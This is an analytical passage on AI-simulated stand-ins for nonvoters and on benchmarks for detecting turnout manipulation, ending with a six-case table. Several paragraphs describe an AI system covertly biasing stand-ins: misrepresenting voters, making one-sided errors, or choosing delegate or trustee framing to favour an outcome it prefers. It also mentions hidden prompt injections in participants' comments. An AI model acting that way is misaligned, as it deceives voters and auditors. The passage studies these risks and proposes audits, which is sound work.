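Stand-ins create a new way to manipulate the result if the AI system that serves the verdict also runs them. In the vote among 1,000 people, 500 stay home, and 300 of those 500 prefer A. Accurate stand-ins would make the result 600 to 400 for A. If the system misrepresents 101 of those 300 as supporters of B, B wins 501 to 499. In the close version of the vote, it needs to misrepresent only 11 of the 500, so stand-ins that are almost 98% accurate could still reverse the result.

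Errors in both directions do much less harm than errors that all favor one side. If a model is wrong about 15% of the absent people on each side in the close vote, A's expected lead falls from 20 to about 17. If the overall error rate is still 15% but every error counts an A supporter as a B supporter, B leads by 130. An accuracy figure therefore doesn't show whether the stand-ins are safe to count.

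A system can bias a counterfactual-turnout benchmark without contacting anyone, so a preference-preservation constraint has nothing to detect. It may not even have to lie about anyone's characteristics. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) shows that a model can change its vote on a proposal for the same described person, depending on whether the prompt tells it to act as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate follows the person's own wishes, while a trustee judges what would be good for them in the long run. A system that prefers one outcome could use whichever instruction produces more votes for it.

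Outsiders could interfere too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines how instructions hidden in participants' comments can amplify some views or suppress others when language models write a group's consensus. The thesis also gives a reason not to reject stand-ins altogether. When researchers trained models on Brazilians' choices between policies, adding the models' predictions to a random sample gave a better estimate of all participants' preferences than the sample alone.

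Cost will not limit the practice much. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that simulating a US presidential election with about 330,000 artificial voters was affordable. The simulation still had the same partisan lean as earlier ones.

Simulated stand-ins for people who didn't vote are safer to use for checking a result than to count as votes. An independent auditor could run several different models, check them against a survey of nonvoters, and ask for a second vote if they all predicted a different winner than the actual one. The second vote would still count only people's own votes.

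### The six test cases

The benchmarks give the following results for the six test cases. "Flags" means that the benchmark's winner differs from the actual vote's. Under equal treatment, everyone gets the same messages, form and feed rules, and the evening session is open to all.

| Case | Actual votes for A and B | No action | Equal treatment | Full turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal reminder | 312 to 320 | Flags | Accepts | Flags |
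| Evening session | 300 to 200 | Flags | Accepts | Accepts |
| Selective reminder | 300 to 320 | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Long form | 198 to 200 | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| False date | 180 to 200 | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Engagement feed | 192 to 200 | Flags, if the alternative is a feed that drives nobody away | Accepts | Flags, if people who left still count |

The no-action benchmark flags everything, so it works as an alarm but doesn't distinguish an evening session from a false date. The full-turnout benchmark accepts the evening session because the session lets the majority win, but it flags the universal reminder, which most people would consider fair.

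Equal treatment gives the same answers as the earlier standards based on intention and selection, but an auditor can apply it without proving a motive or showing that the platform predicted anyone's vote. In the long-form case, A wins by 300 to 200 if everyone gets the short form. If everyone gets the long form and B's supporters give up as often as A's, A still wins by 198 to 132, so the platform can't use either kind of equal treatment to justify B's victory.

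Equal treatment still permits the engagement feed, which applies one rule to everyone but drives out A's supporters. Like a rule against selection, it would permit sending everyone a false date. If the false date stops 40% of would-be voters on each side, A wins by 180 to 120, as A would have won an honest vote, and none of the three benchmarks flags the manipulation.
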